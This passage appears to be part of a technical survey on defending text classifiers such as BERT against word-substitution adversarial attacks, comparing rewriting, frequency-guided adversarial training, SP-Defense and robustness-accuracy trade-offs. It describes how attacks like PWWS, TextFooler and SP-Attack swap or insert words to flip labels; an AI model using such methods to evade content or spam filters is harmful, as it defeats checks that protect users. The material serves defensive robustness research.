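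The table shows some of the results for PWWS. The robust accuracies come from samples of 200 texts.

| Classifier and texts | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, encoded | PWWS, ordinary | PWWS, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDb | 88.7% | 86.8% | 4.4% | 71.1% |
| BERT, IMDb | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
| BERT, AG News | 94.6% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| BERT, Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% | 76.2% | 34.3% | 66.8% |

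With BERT on IMDb, accuracy was 89.3% under all three attacks in the study, almost the same as on clean text. Accuracy stayed this high partly because the attacks seem to have drawn on the same counter-fitted vectors as the encoder, so the encoder removes many of their substitutions before the text reaches the classifier. An attacker with a different list of synonyms could more easily replace a word with one from another group.

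The researchers tested how much frequency mattered by sorting only part of the vocabulary by frequency and shuffling the rest. With a completely random order, the encoding gave much less protection, though still more than training on attacked texts. Sorting the 400 most frequent words was enough to make BERT robust, while the CNN and the LSTMs needed about 5,000. Accuracy on clean texts hardly changed.

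There are two possible reasons for this. A common code may help because the classifier has learned that word better. Changing the order also changes the groups, and may split close synonyms between two codes. The paper stresses the second reason. Keeping the groups fixed and choosing a random member of each as its code would show how much the first contributes.

Merging words also removes differences in meaning. The researchers tested how much this might matter by replacing 10% of the words in AG News texts with random dictionary words, which lowered an ordinary CNN's accuracy by only 2.4%. This result is only weak evidence that merging does little harm. A news item usually contains several words that reveal its topic, so losing a few matters little, whereas the sentiment of a short review may depend on one adjective. Random changes also mostly miss the important words, while an encoding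 changes the same words every time.

### Where rewriting goes wrong

Apart from the invented line about acting, the examples below are changes that FGWS made to texts nobody had attacked.

| Problem | Original wording | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "a tony hawk skating video" | "a kevin pitch skating video" |
| Technical term | "dvd playback setup" | "dvd editing setup" |
| Wrong word sense | "stump speech" | "stamp words" |
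| Lost intensity (invented) | "abysmal acting" | "bad acting" |
| Rare word that carries the label | "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" | "i disagree recommend this dvd" |

Names and technical terms are often rare without being suspicious, and many have no real synonym. Word vectors still supply neighbours for them, such as another first name for "Tony". In the text containing that name, FGWS also changed the closing words "jersey shore techno" to "new sea music". RoBERTa labelled the original negative with 83.6% confidence and the new version positive with 65.7%, so FGWS raised a false alarm. A list of protected names would prevent some of these errors, but an attacker could then try using those names as substitutes, since FGWS would not replace them.

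Defenders risk choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word because they use much the same synonym lists as attackers. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts the suggestions on such lists by type, with one category for words that match the wrong sense and another for antonyms. The suggestions from counter-fitted vectors for "on" included "dated", "relating" and the Spanish word "sobre". Choosing the most frequent candidate probably makes this problem worse, because common words tend to have many meanings. The errors are often harmless, though. RoBERTa still classified a review as positive with 100.0% confidence when "stamp words" replaced "stump speech".

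Losing intensity does little damage when a classifier has only two categories, since "bad acting" is still a complaint. It would matter more for a classifier that assigns one to five stars or ranks threats by severity. Rewriting can also increase the intensity of a text. FGWS changed a "plotless" storyline to an "unwatchable" one, which did no harm because the review was already negative.

Replacement errors are more serious when the rare word is strong evidence for the label. "Wholeheartedly" is rare in the IMDb training set, but it is good evidence of a positive review. After FGWS replaced it with "disagree" and changed several other words, RoBERTa's prediction went from positive, with 99.4% confidence, to negative, with 50.1%. The two words aren't synonyms, but people often write them together, which may be why their vectors are close. ADFAR and the Synonym Encoding Method use counter-fitted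 vectors, which should prevent some of these replacements. The risk seems greatest in filters for abuse or spam, where a rare insult or drug name may be the only evidence, and replacing it with a harmless common word would remove that evidence.

FGWS can also miss the attacker's substitutions and replace an original word instead. PWWS altered a review that praised "anime magic" as "unmistakable and hard to resist", changing "magic" to "deception" and "hard to resist" to "laborious to hold". FGWS left these substitutions in place and changed only "unmistakable" to "subtle". RoBERTa's confidence in the wrong label rose from 84.4% to 97.8%.

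In another review, the Genetic attack changed "old killings" to "ancient killings". "Ancient" occurs about 160 times in the IMDb training set and "old" about 3,000 times. FGWS changed nothing in this text, probably because "ancient" was above the frequency threshold. DISP restored the correct label, negative, but only by changing "not a repulsive film" to "not a good film". This counts as a success in the accuracy figures, although the new phrase means nearly the opposite of what the reviewer wrote.

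## Training the classifier on substitutions chosen by frequency

A defender can train the classifier to handle altered wording rather than rewrite incoming text. Lu and colleagues did this by training classifiers on substitutions that lower the n-gram frequency of the training texts.

### Two goals for the same search

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is still learning. For each training text, a search looks for the permitted version that the classifier handles worst, and the classifier then trains on that version with the original label. The measure is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's score for the correct label falls:

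training version = the permitted version with the highest loss

Lu and colleagues kept the permitted versions and the labels but changed the goal:

training version = the permitted version with the lowest average n-gram frequency

The first goal depends on the classifier, so the worst version changes as the classifier learns, while the second depends only on a frequency table. For single words, the exact answer is the rarest member of each substitution set, which requires no search. For word pairs, each choice affects the counts of its neighbours, so the best combination is harder to find.

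The second goal makes sense only if classifiers tend to have a high loss on rare wording. Most successful attacks replace words with less frequent ones, which suggests that this is true.

### Mixtures of synonyms

A search can't move gradually from "impressed" to "amazed", because there is no word halfway between them. There is a vector halfway, though, and *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) describes a training method that uses such vectors. Each word in the training text becomes a mixture of its synonyms:

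mixture = weight 1 × vector of synonym 1 + weight 2 × vector of synonym 2 + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the possible mixtures form the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest region that contains their vectors and every point between them. A mixture with one weight near 1 is almost a real word. The method controls how often this happens by drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of numbers that add up to 1. It then uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, to adjust the weights and increase the loss.

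*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) gives three reasons for using the convex hull: it contains every permitted substitute, it is the smallest convex region that does, and gradients can move through it smoothly. Most points in the hull still don't correspond to any word. According to *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022), the 2021 method therefore favours mixtures in which a few synonyms have most of the weight, while the Dirichlet method enlarges the hull to include the synonyms of each synonym.

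### One update for "impressed"

Lu and colleagues adopted the Dirichlet method's framework and compared three ways of adjusting the weights. ADV-G follows the gradients. ADV-F1 uses single-word counts and ADV-F2 uses counts of word pairs. Both frequency versions apply the same rule:

change in a synonym's weight = −step size × synonym's count / √(sum of the squared counts of all the synonyms)

In ADV-F1, the count is how often the synonym occurs. In ADV-F2, it is the combined count of the two word pairs the synonym would form with the words before and after it.

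This example uses the phrase "be impressed by" from earlier, with "stunning", "amazed" and "awed" as synonyms. The counts for "stunning" are real, and the other counts are invented. The synonyms start with equal weights of 0.33, and the step size is 0.2. To keep the example short, the mixture leaves out the original phrase, and the weights are divided by their new total after the step so that they add up to 1 again.

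| Synonym | Word count | New weight in ADV-F1 | Count of the two pairs | New weight in ADV-F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stunning | 22 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.46 |
| amazed | 12 | 0.34 | 4 | 0.24 |
| awed | 4 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.30 |

For "amazed" in ADV-F2, the square root is √(0 + 16 + 9) = 5, so the weight falls by 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.16, from 0.33 to 0.17. The three weights now add up to 0.72, and dividing by this total brings the weight of "amazed" to 0.24. No weight rises before the division, so "stunning" gains only because the other two weights fall.

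Selecting by single-word counts yields "awed", which is rare but fits the sentence, while selecting by pair counts yields "stunning", the word that the attack used. ADV-F2 therefore trains the classifier on more of the broken grammar that attackers produce.

The rule uses raw counts, so one very common synonym can dominate it. With counts of 10,000, 50 and 0, the first synonym loses almost the full step, the second loses 0.5% of it and the third loses nothing. The update moves away from the common word but hardly distinguishes between the other two. Taking logarithms of the counts would help, as it does when averaging counts.

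### The training loop

The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Count the n-grams in the training set.
2. Take a training text and give the synonyms of each word random weights.
3. Build the mixtures, run the classifier on them, and calculate how its parameters should change to reduce the loss.
4. Add the n-grams of the altered text to the frequency table, then update the synonym weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then apply the sum of the parameter changes to the classifier.

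Word counts replace gradients only in the choice of mixtures. The classifier still learns from its errors in the usual way.

If the frequency table were not refreshed, the same rarest synonym would have the advantage in every round. With a refreshed table, repeatedly adding "awed" during training raises its count until another synonym is rarer, and that synonym's weight then starts to grow. Over many rounds, the classifier should therefore see a wider range of rare wording than with a fixed table.

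### Results on film reviews and news

The next table shows clean accuracy, followed by the average accuracy under PWWS, TextFooler and LocalSearch, in per cent.

| Texts | Classifier | Ordinary training | Gradients (ADV-G) | Word counts (ADV-F1) | Pair counts (ADV-F2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | CNN | 88.7 / 3.4 | 83.8 / 70.4 | 87.3 / 69.9 | 87.6 / 70.9 |
| IMDb | LSTM | 87.4 / 3.8 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 87.0 / 67.9 | 86.5 / 70.8 |
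| IMDb | BERT | 94.1 / 24.8 | 92.9 / 62.3 | 93.2 / 65.6 | 93.3 / 66.3 |
| AG News | CNN | 92.0 / 54.6 | 91.1 / 84.7 | 91.2 / 83.1 | 91.4 / 84.5 |
| AG News | LSTM | 92.8 / 58.6 | 92.9 / 88.2 | 92.9 / 86.4 | 92.9 / 87.2 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.7 / 64.0 | 94.5 / 85.4 | 94.0 / 83.6 | 94.5 / 84.7 |

Averaged over the three classifiers, robust accuracy on IMDb rose from 10.7% to 68.2% with gradients, 67.8% with word counts and 69.3% with pair counts. On AG News it rose from 59.1% to 86.1% with gradients, 84.4% with word counts and 85.5% with pair counts.

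These averages don't show whether pair counts or gradients are better. On IMDb, pair counts led mainly because of BERT, where they were 4 points ahead, while gradients did better with the LSTM. On AG News, gradients were slightly ahead with all three classifiers. If each attack used 1,000 test texts, chance alone would shift a robust accuracy of 70% by about 1.4 points, and repeated training runs could add further variation. Pair counts beat word counts by only a small margin, but they did so in all 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack.

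Pair counts have their clearest advantage over gradients in clean accuracy on IMDb. Gradient training lowered it by 4.9 points for the CNN and 3.9 for the LSTM, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for pair counts. Gradient training may do worse because some of the mixtures with the highest loss change the sentiment, and training on these with the original label teaches the classifier something false. Rare synonyms may be more likely to sound odd without changing the sentiment. With BERT the difference between the two methods was only 0.4 points, and on AG News all three methods lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point.

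### Training on sequences of one to four words

In a separate test, Lu and colleagues compared substitutions that lowered the frequency of sequences of one, two, three or four words. They added altered versions of the training texts to the training set, without mixtures or repeated updates, and then used PWWS to attack 1,000 AG News texts.

Robust accuracy was highest with sequences of two or three words, and pairs did better than single words with all three classifiers. With sequences of four words, almost any substitution qualifies, and robust accuracy was close to that from adding randomly altered texts. Lu and colleagues present these results only as a chart and say they can't explain why pairs work best. They did not combine sequences of different lengths, and they limited the full training loop to single words and pairs to save memory and time.

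### Gradients also lead to rare wording

Lu and colleagues counted the n-grams in all the texts each method used in training and adjusted for the amount of text. With both gradient and frequency training, the most common n-grams made up a smaller share than in the original training set, and rare ones a larger share. ADV-G doesn't use a frequency table, so searching for a high loss must by itself have led to rare wording.

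This partly supports using frequency in place of gradients, but choosing synonyms at random would also have made the distribution more even, since most words on a synonym list are rare. A version with random weights would show how much of the shift comes from the gradients.

Both kinds of training also made the classifiers better at handling rare wording in the test set. In a chart by Lu and colleagues, the trained classifiers give the correct label scores between 0.8 and 1 for texts with lowered n-gram frequency.

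### A two-step defence without word counts

Hauser and colleagues also trained BERT on substitutions, but they chose the replacements without using word counts. For each batch of training texts, their method uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most to the classifier, leaving out function words. It replaces each with a word that has a similarity of at least 0.5 among counter-fitted vectors, and adds the altered texts to the originals. Less similar words have a higher chance of selection, because attackers tend to use them:

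chance of picking a word ∝ 1 − similarity to the original

A word with a similarity of 0.6 is thus four times as likely to come up as one with 0.9.

In the second step, when someone submits a text, the method makes eight versions of it, randomly replacing 40% of the words in each with similar words. It adds up the classifier's raw scores for each category across the eight versions and chooses the category with the highest total. This resembles a vote in which more confident predictions count for more.

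The table compares the two steps with two kinds of adversarial training. In one, the researchers ran TextFooler on the whole training set and trained a new classifier on the resulting texts and the originals. In the other, they created attacks during training, following a faster method by Meng and colleagues.

| Defence | AG News: clean accuracy | AG News: TextFooler success | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: TextFooler success |
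|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Step 1, training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Step 2, voting | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Both steps | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| Training on finished attacks | 94.3% | 56.2% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Attacks created during training | 92.8% | 34.5% | 95.9% | 59.5% |

On AG News, training on random replacements took 5.5 hours and creating attacks during training took 160, but the slower method protected the classifier better. On Yelp, training on random replacements took 9 hours, compared with 108, and gave better protection, although Hauser and colleagues stopped the slower method while it was still improving.

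Training on finished attacks did not help on Yelp, even with 179,335 attacked reviews. Hauser and colleagues suspect that Yelp reviews are too easy to attack. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, and 26% of its Yelp texts differed from the originals by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Such texts contain few new words for the classifier to learn from. This suggests that training texts should contain more changes than an attacker needs, which both the 40% rule and the mixtures provide.

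With both steps, PWWS and BERT-Attack also succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts. But Hauser and colleagues had restricted these attacks to words with a similarity of at least 0.5, which alone had cut PWWS's success rate on AG News from 65% to 16%.

All the attacks targeted the classifier without the voting step, so the figures measure how many finished attacks the vote can reverse. An attacker who could query the whole system would receive scores that include the effect of the vote. Hauser and colleagues expect such attacks to remain difficult because the random replacements would interfere with the search for important words, but they did not test this.

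### Combining training with rewriting

Training on rare wording can be combined with rewriting the input towards common wording, because the training adds to what the classifier has already learned. A classifier that has learned "odoriferous" can still handle "sweet", so the rewriting should do no harm. If the rewriting leaves an unusual word in place, the training gives the classifier a better chance of handling it correctly.

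Hauser and colleagues show that training and voting can support each other, although they replace words with random similar words rather than common ones. Voting alone reversed most attacks but lowered clean accuracy on AG News by 6.7 points, because BERT had never seen texts with 40% of their words replaced. After training on such texts, BERT lost only 0.7 points compared with no defence. The training also reduced TextFooler's remaining success rate from 10.3% to 3.9% on AG News and from 6.1% to 4.4% on Yelp.

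Rewriting with common synonyms should depend less on training the classifier on rewritten texts, because its output stays closer to the original training texts. It can still produce phrases like "stamp words", so this training may help too.

### Rare words or simply more synonyms?

A classifier that is trained on altered texts is trained on more synonyms, whichever rule selects them. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) relies on this effect alone. It replaces words with random synonyms, draws new ones in each pass through the training set, and keeps the original labels. It aims to teach the classifier to give the same label to all versions of a text made by substituting synonyms, including those an attacker might find later.

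The results from Lu and colleagues suggest that this general exposure may account for most of the benefit. ADV-F1 and ADV-F2 use the same mixtures and differ only in that ADV-F1 counts words and ADV-F2 counts pairs. Counting pairs added 1.5 points on IMDb and 1.1 on AG News, while the total gains over ordinary training were about 59 and 26 points. Gradients and word counts also gave similar results, so the direction of the search may matter little once the classifier trains on mixtures of synonyms. Testing this would require a comparison with a classifier trained on mixtures with random weights, which is missing.

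The test with sequences of one to four words does include random substitutions, and lowering the pair frequency gave better results than these, so frequency probably has some effect of its own. But random substitutions also lower the frequency of most texts, so the test compares a strong frequency drop with a weaker one.

A cleaner experiment would train two classifiers on the same texts with the same words replaced, using synonyms rarer than the original words for one classifier and synonyms about as common for the other. Human judges would check that the replacements don't change the texts' labels. If the two classifiers resisted attacks equally well, the defender could drop the frequency table and choose synonyms at random.

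### SP-Defense counts words by category

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, use corpus counts differently. They noticed that many successful attacks change only one word, including 49% of TextFooler's successes against BERT on one-sentence film reviews. The same words also worked repeatedly. For example, inserting "online" made a classifier label one business story after another as technology news.

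To measure this weakness, they put every word in BERT's vocabulary into every position of their sample texts. On AG News, 95% of the words could each change BERT's label for at least 6.5% of the texts, and each of the top 0.1% could change it for at least 38.7%. These figures count altered texts whether or not they make sense. Their attack, SP-Attack, tries the 50 most effective words and picks the altered text that best combines fluency with similarity to the original. It succeeded against BERT in 82.7% of attempts on AG News.

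Their training method, SP-Defense, alters one word at a time in three ways. The first inserts a random word, and the second uses gradients to choose a damaging one. The third uses counts from the training set to find words that are typical of another category:

log count in another category − log count in the correct category > 1

With natural logarithms, a word qualifies if it is more than 2.7 times as frequent in the other category. Suppose "online" occurs 100 times in business stories and 900 times in technology stories. The difference in log frequency is ln 9, or about 2.2, which is above the threshold of 1, so SP-Defense may insert "online" into a business story and train the classifier to keep the label "business". Half of each batch consists of texts altered using gradients, and the other half is a random mixture of original texts and texts altered in the two other ways.

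The table shows SP-Attack's success rate against BERT after different kinds of training. MR is the collection of one-sentence film reviews, and A2T is a gradient-based attack designed for adversarial training.

| Texts | Ordinary training | Random words | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| MR | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
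| Hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |

On average, random words lowered the success rate by 8 points, A2T by 15 and SP-Defense by 30. Clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points on AG News and fell by up to 1.3 points on the other three datasets. The results were less consistent with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On MR, SP-Attack succeeded 73.2% of the time after ordinary training and 73.4% after SP-Defense. Across both classifiers, SP-Defense also lowered the success rates of three older attacks in 20 of 24 cases.

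These comparisons test the three kinds of alteration together, so they don't show how much the counts contribute. The counts also serve a different purpose than in ADV-F2. A word can be common overall and still appear mostly in texts from the wrong category, like many of the words that BERT-Attack inserts. SP-Defense might therefore help against substitutes that cause no frequency drop. However, some of the words it adds may change a text's true category. Adding "terrible" to a short positive review may make it negative, and the classifier then trains on a wrong label.

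### Shared word lists and small classifiers

Later training methods have mostly used other approaches. The methods of Bouri and Saoud (2025) and Bouri and colleagues (2026) don't use frequency to choose synonyms. SP-Defense is the recent method most similar to ADV-F2, but it counts words by category instead of identifying rare ones.

Most of the tests give the defender useful information about the attack. Lu and colleagues used one substitution set for all their defences, and the attacks seem to have been limited to it too. On AG News, TextFooler succeeded against ordinary BERT in about 26% of attempts in Lu and colleagues' experiments, compared with 85% in Hauser and colleagues'. Hauser and colleagues always matched their defence's similarity threshold to the attack's. Classifiers trained on the attacker's own substitution list will probably do worse against an attacker who uses a different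 one.

The attacks are also old. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a newer defence with TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger. TextBugger dates from 2018 and changes individual letters as well as whole words. According to the paper, TextAttack, a popular program for running such attacks, offers little support for newer methods.

The results for ADV-F1 and ADV-F2 come from only two datasets, IMDb and AG News. The three training studies use only BERT, its close relatives and older networks as classifiers, although the subtitle of the paper by Xu and colleagues refers to large language models. Anyone applying ADV-F2 to a large language model would also have to decide which corpus to count word frequencies in, since the pretraining text probably matters more than the examples used to adapt the model to a task.

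## Weighing robustness gained against accuracy lost

A defence against word substitution can make a classifier less accurate on texts that nobody has attacked. These texts usually make up most of the traffic, so a small loss of accuracy on them can outweigh a large gain on attacked texts.

### Where the accuracy goes

Merging words removes information that the classifier could use. Suppose the simple classifier that adds up one weight per word gives "superb" +2.0 and "good" +0.5. A favourable review contains "superb", and its other words add up to −1.0, so its total is +1.0. If a defence gives both words the same code, the code's weight will be close to the weight of "good", the more common word. If the code's weight is +0.6, the review's total drops to −0.4 and the classifier labels it negative.

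Training a classifier to give the same answer for all synonyms makes it less accurate where the synonyms differ in meaning. In a review, "a cheap thriller" is usually a complaint, while "an inexpensive thriller" is a remark about the budget. A classifier that has to treat the two phrases alike will get some reviews wrong.

Detectors don't change the classifier's answers, but they also flag honest writers' texts that use unusual wording. Specialists, dialect speakers and people writing in a second language seem most likely to be flagged by mistake. The harm depends on what happens to a flagged text.

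### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The ordinary error is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches. Zhang and colleagues allow any change up to a fixed distance, but the two errors also add up to the robust error when the permitted changes are a set of word substitutions.

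The table applies this split to the CNN that Lu and colleagues trained on IMDb and attacked with PWWS.

| Training | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3% | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Gradients (ADV-G) | 16.2% | 13.8% | 30.0% |
| Pair counts (ADV-F2) | 12.4% | 17.4% | 29.8% |

Gradient training leaves fewer texts near the boundary but misclassifies more texts before any attack, so the two methods have almost the same robust error. A stronger attack than PWWS could raise the boundary errors.

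Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between accuracy and robustness with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide this range into narrow strips of equal width, and the correct label alternates from strip to strip. An attacker can move any input by the width of one strip. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no ordinary error, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can always push an input into the next strip. A classifier that labels every input "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

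Their training method, TRADES, penalizes a classifier for changing its answer near a training input. In this example, a heavier penalty moves the result from the first classifier towards the second.

The conflict between robustness and accuracy is severe because the attacker can change an input so that the other label becomes correct, while robust error is still measured against the original label. A synonym list that includes "good" as a replacement for "bad" creates the same problem.

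### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that a trade-off can be unavoidable even with unlimited training data. In their example, each input has one reliable clue, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each a number that is slightly higher on average for one label than for the other.

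With 10,000 weak clues, an average shift of 0.03 in either direction is enough for their mean to predict the label more than 99% of the time, although each clue varies with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can change every clue by 0.06 reverses all the shifts, and the mean then points to the wrong label. The reliable clue hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for any classifier on this task:

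robust accuracy ≤ 19 × ordinary error

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable clue has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

In a film review, the reliable clue could be a plain verdict such as "don't waste your money". A weak clue could be that favourable reviews use "film" slightly more often than "movie". A classifier gains a little accuracy from many such differences, and an attacker with a list of synonyms can reverse them. But the attacker in the proof changes every clue, whereas word-substitution attacks often have to leave most words unchanged.

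Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the trade-off disappears if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most r, and inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. An attacked input is then within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is right on all inputs, attacked or not, except for ties at exactly r.

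In four image datasets, excluding a few duplicate or very noisy images, the closest images from different classes were separated by at least three times the usual attack distance. The proof requires only twice that distance.

For word substitution, the equivalent condition is that two texts with different correct labels never share a permitted version. If every substitution preserves the correct label, the condition holds, because a shared version would need both labels. Yang and colleagues' argument then applies, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. If the substitution list allows "good" to replace "bad", the condition fails and the classifier has to get some texts wrong.

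Many real synonyms fall between these cases. Two people may write almost the same lukewarm review and give the film different ratings. If their choice of words is slightly correlated with the rating, a classifier that ignores it loses some accuracy, as in the example from Tsipras and colleagues.

Measuring distances between texts in a dataset wouldn't show whether robustness requires giving up accuracy. Substitution doesn't change the number of words, so two reviews of different lengths can never be turned into the same text. Nearly all IMDb reviews would therefore pass such a test, even if the list of allowed substitutes included antonyms. Asking people whether altered texts keep their labels is more useful. The sentiment ratings that Alzantot and colleagues collected suggest that most of their substitutions didn't force a trade-off, but that a minority may have.

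Training may not produce an accurate and robust classifier even where one exists. Yang and colleagues found that models trained with robust methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of the methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also warns against assuming that a robust classifier can be learned from data just because one exists.

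### Why a narrower substitution set should cost less

A classifier that gives the same answer for every text in a large permitted set also does so for any smaller set within it. Removing permitted substitutions therefore can't lower the best clean accuracy a fully robust classifier could reach, and may raise it. The gain is largest if the removed words are those that change the label.

Likelihood is an imperfect guide to which replacement words are suitable, so a likelihood limit still needs a filter to remove meaning-changing replacements such as "good" for "bad".

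The argument also concerns the best possible classifier, and classifiers trained in practice may behave differently. The comparison between pair counts and gradients doesn't test the argument, because both methods used the same substitution set. A direct test would train one classifier with the most likely half of each substitution set and another with a random half, then compare their clean accuracy. It would also measure their accuracy under attacks that use the full set, since a narrow set that doesn't reduce clean accuracy may also provide very little protection.

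### How common attacks must be for a defence to pay

A classifier's accuracy in use depends on how many of the incoming texts carry an attack:

accuracy in use = (1 − attack rate) × clean accuracy + attack rate × robust accuracy

A defence pays once the attack rate exceeds the point where both versions of the classifier are equally accurate:

break-even attack rate = clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + robust accuracy gained)

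Without a defence, the IMDb CNN has 88.7% clean accuracy and 2.3% robust accuracy under PWWS. Training with pair counts lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points to 87.6% and raises robust accuracy by 67.9 points to 70.2%. Its break-even rate, the share of attacked reviews at which the defence leaves overall accuracy unchanged, is 1.1 / (1.1 + 67.9), or about 1.6%. Gradient training gives 83.8% clean and 70.0% robust accuracy, so its break-even rate is 4.9 / 72.6, or about 6.7%. If 5% of reviews were attacked, the CNN would classify 84.4% of all reviews correctly without a defence, 86.7% with pair counts and 83.1% with gradient training.

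Pair counts have a smaller advantage with BERT, where they break even at an attack rate of 2.4%, compared with 4.0% for gradients. With the LSTM on AG News, both methods improve overall accuracy at any attack rate, because clean accuracy rose by 0.1 points.

Small errors in measuring clean accuracy change the break-even rate a lot. The rate would be 0.9% if the CNN's true accuracy loss with pair counts were half a point smaller, and 2.3% if it were half a point larger.

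The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the gain in robust accuracy has ten times the weight, and the break-even rate for pair counts falls to 0.16%. In a spam filter, attackers alter only spam, so robust accuracy should be measured on spam alone. The defence can also change the attack rate, because some attackers may give up and others may try more often.

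### Defences that raise clean accuracy

In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared ten existing defences and one of their own under the same conditions, using BERT. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words in IMDb reviews and 30% in AG News texts, with up to 50 candidate replacements per word. Defences that needed a synonym list used a different one from the attackers, although the two overlapped considerably.

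The next table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent. FreeLB trains on word vectors shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and FreeLB++, from Li and colleagues, removes the limit on the size of the shifts. DNE is the Dirichlet method, and ASCC is the 2021 method that favours mixtures of a few synonyms. The break-even rates are calculated from the accuracies.

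| Defence | AG News | Break-even rate | IMDb | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 19.1 | – | 92.1 / 10.3 | – |
| FreeLB | 94.7 / 31.6 | 0% | 93.0 / 29.4 | 0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 / 51.5 | 0% | 93.2 / 45.3 | 0% |
| SAFER | 94.3 / 31.8 | 1.6% | 91.5 / 39.5 | 2.0% |
| DNE | 93.9 / 28.7 | 5.9% | 90.4 / 28.0 | 8.8% |
| ASCC | 92.3 / 28.2 | 19% | 87.8 / 19.4 | 32% |

FreeLB++ raised clean accuracy on both datasets, so these figures show no loss of accuracy to weigh against its robustness. The gain on AG News may be due to chance, because another table in the paper lists FreeLB at 95.4% there instead of 94.7%. The IMDb gain of 1.1 points is more convincing, since it amounts to about 275 more correctly classified reviews out of 25,000.

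Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. Robust training, which uses altered images, raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially of handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many. When there are few, the altered images act as extra training data. Training on substitutions might help with rare words for the same reason, since even a large training set has few examples of them, but the experiment didn't involve text.

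Li and colleagues also varied how many steps the training takes to find harmful vectors. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, while the robust accuracy of FreeLB++ peaked at 30. Both measures therefore improve up to 5 steps, and a trade-off appears only beyond that. Li and colleagues suggest that too many steps make the altered examples too unlike real text.

Better synonyms don't always reduce the accuracy a defence loses. When Li and colleagues gave SAFER, DNE and ASCC the attackers' counter-fitted list, clean accuracy on AG News fell by another 0.5 to 0.9 points. This is evidence against attributing ASCC's losses to antonyms in the defenders' lists, which used ordinary GloVe vectors.

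Using the attackers' list raised accuracy under TextFooler by 11 to 16 points. Without it, the three defences kept only 37% to 46% of their robustness gains. The CNN figures above come from tests where the attacks and defences seem to have shared a list. If those robustness gains shrank to 40% of their reported size, the break-even rate would rise from 1.6% to 3.9% for pair counts and from 6.7% to 15% for gradients.

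A defence can also appear to gain robustness with little loss of accuracy because it hides information from the attacker. When SAFER counted votes instead of averaging scores, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%, with no change in clean accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the rise to the attack's reliance on informative scores to find good substitutions. They recommend averaging scores when comparing defences.

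More recent evidence is mixed. Bouri and Saoud reported in 2025 that their method raised the clean accuracy of an IMDb CNN from 89.7% to 90.2%, and its accuracy under PWWS from 0.6% to 76.3%. In the same test, interval bounds lowered clean accuracy to 81.7% and the Synonym Encoding Method lowered it to 87.6%, which gives break-even rates of 9.6% and 3.3%. On Yahoo! Answers, however, their method lowered an LSTM's clean accuracy by 1.7 points. The undefended version of S4, a newer type of network for long sequences, also had higher clean accuracy than any defended version. These are the developers' own results, but they suggest that the size of the trade-off depends on the method and the classifier, and can be close to zero.

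### Most alarms can be false

Against PWWS on IMDb, FGWS detected 76.4% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of untouched reviews. Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming reviews carry a successful attack:

| | Reviews | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 76 |
| Not attacked | 9,900 | 921 |
| Total | 10,000 | 997 |

Only 76 of the 997 flagged reviews, or about 8%, are real attacks, so a person checking them would read 13 on average to find one attack. For half of the flagged reviews to be real attacks, about 11% of all incoming reviews would have to be attacks.

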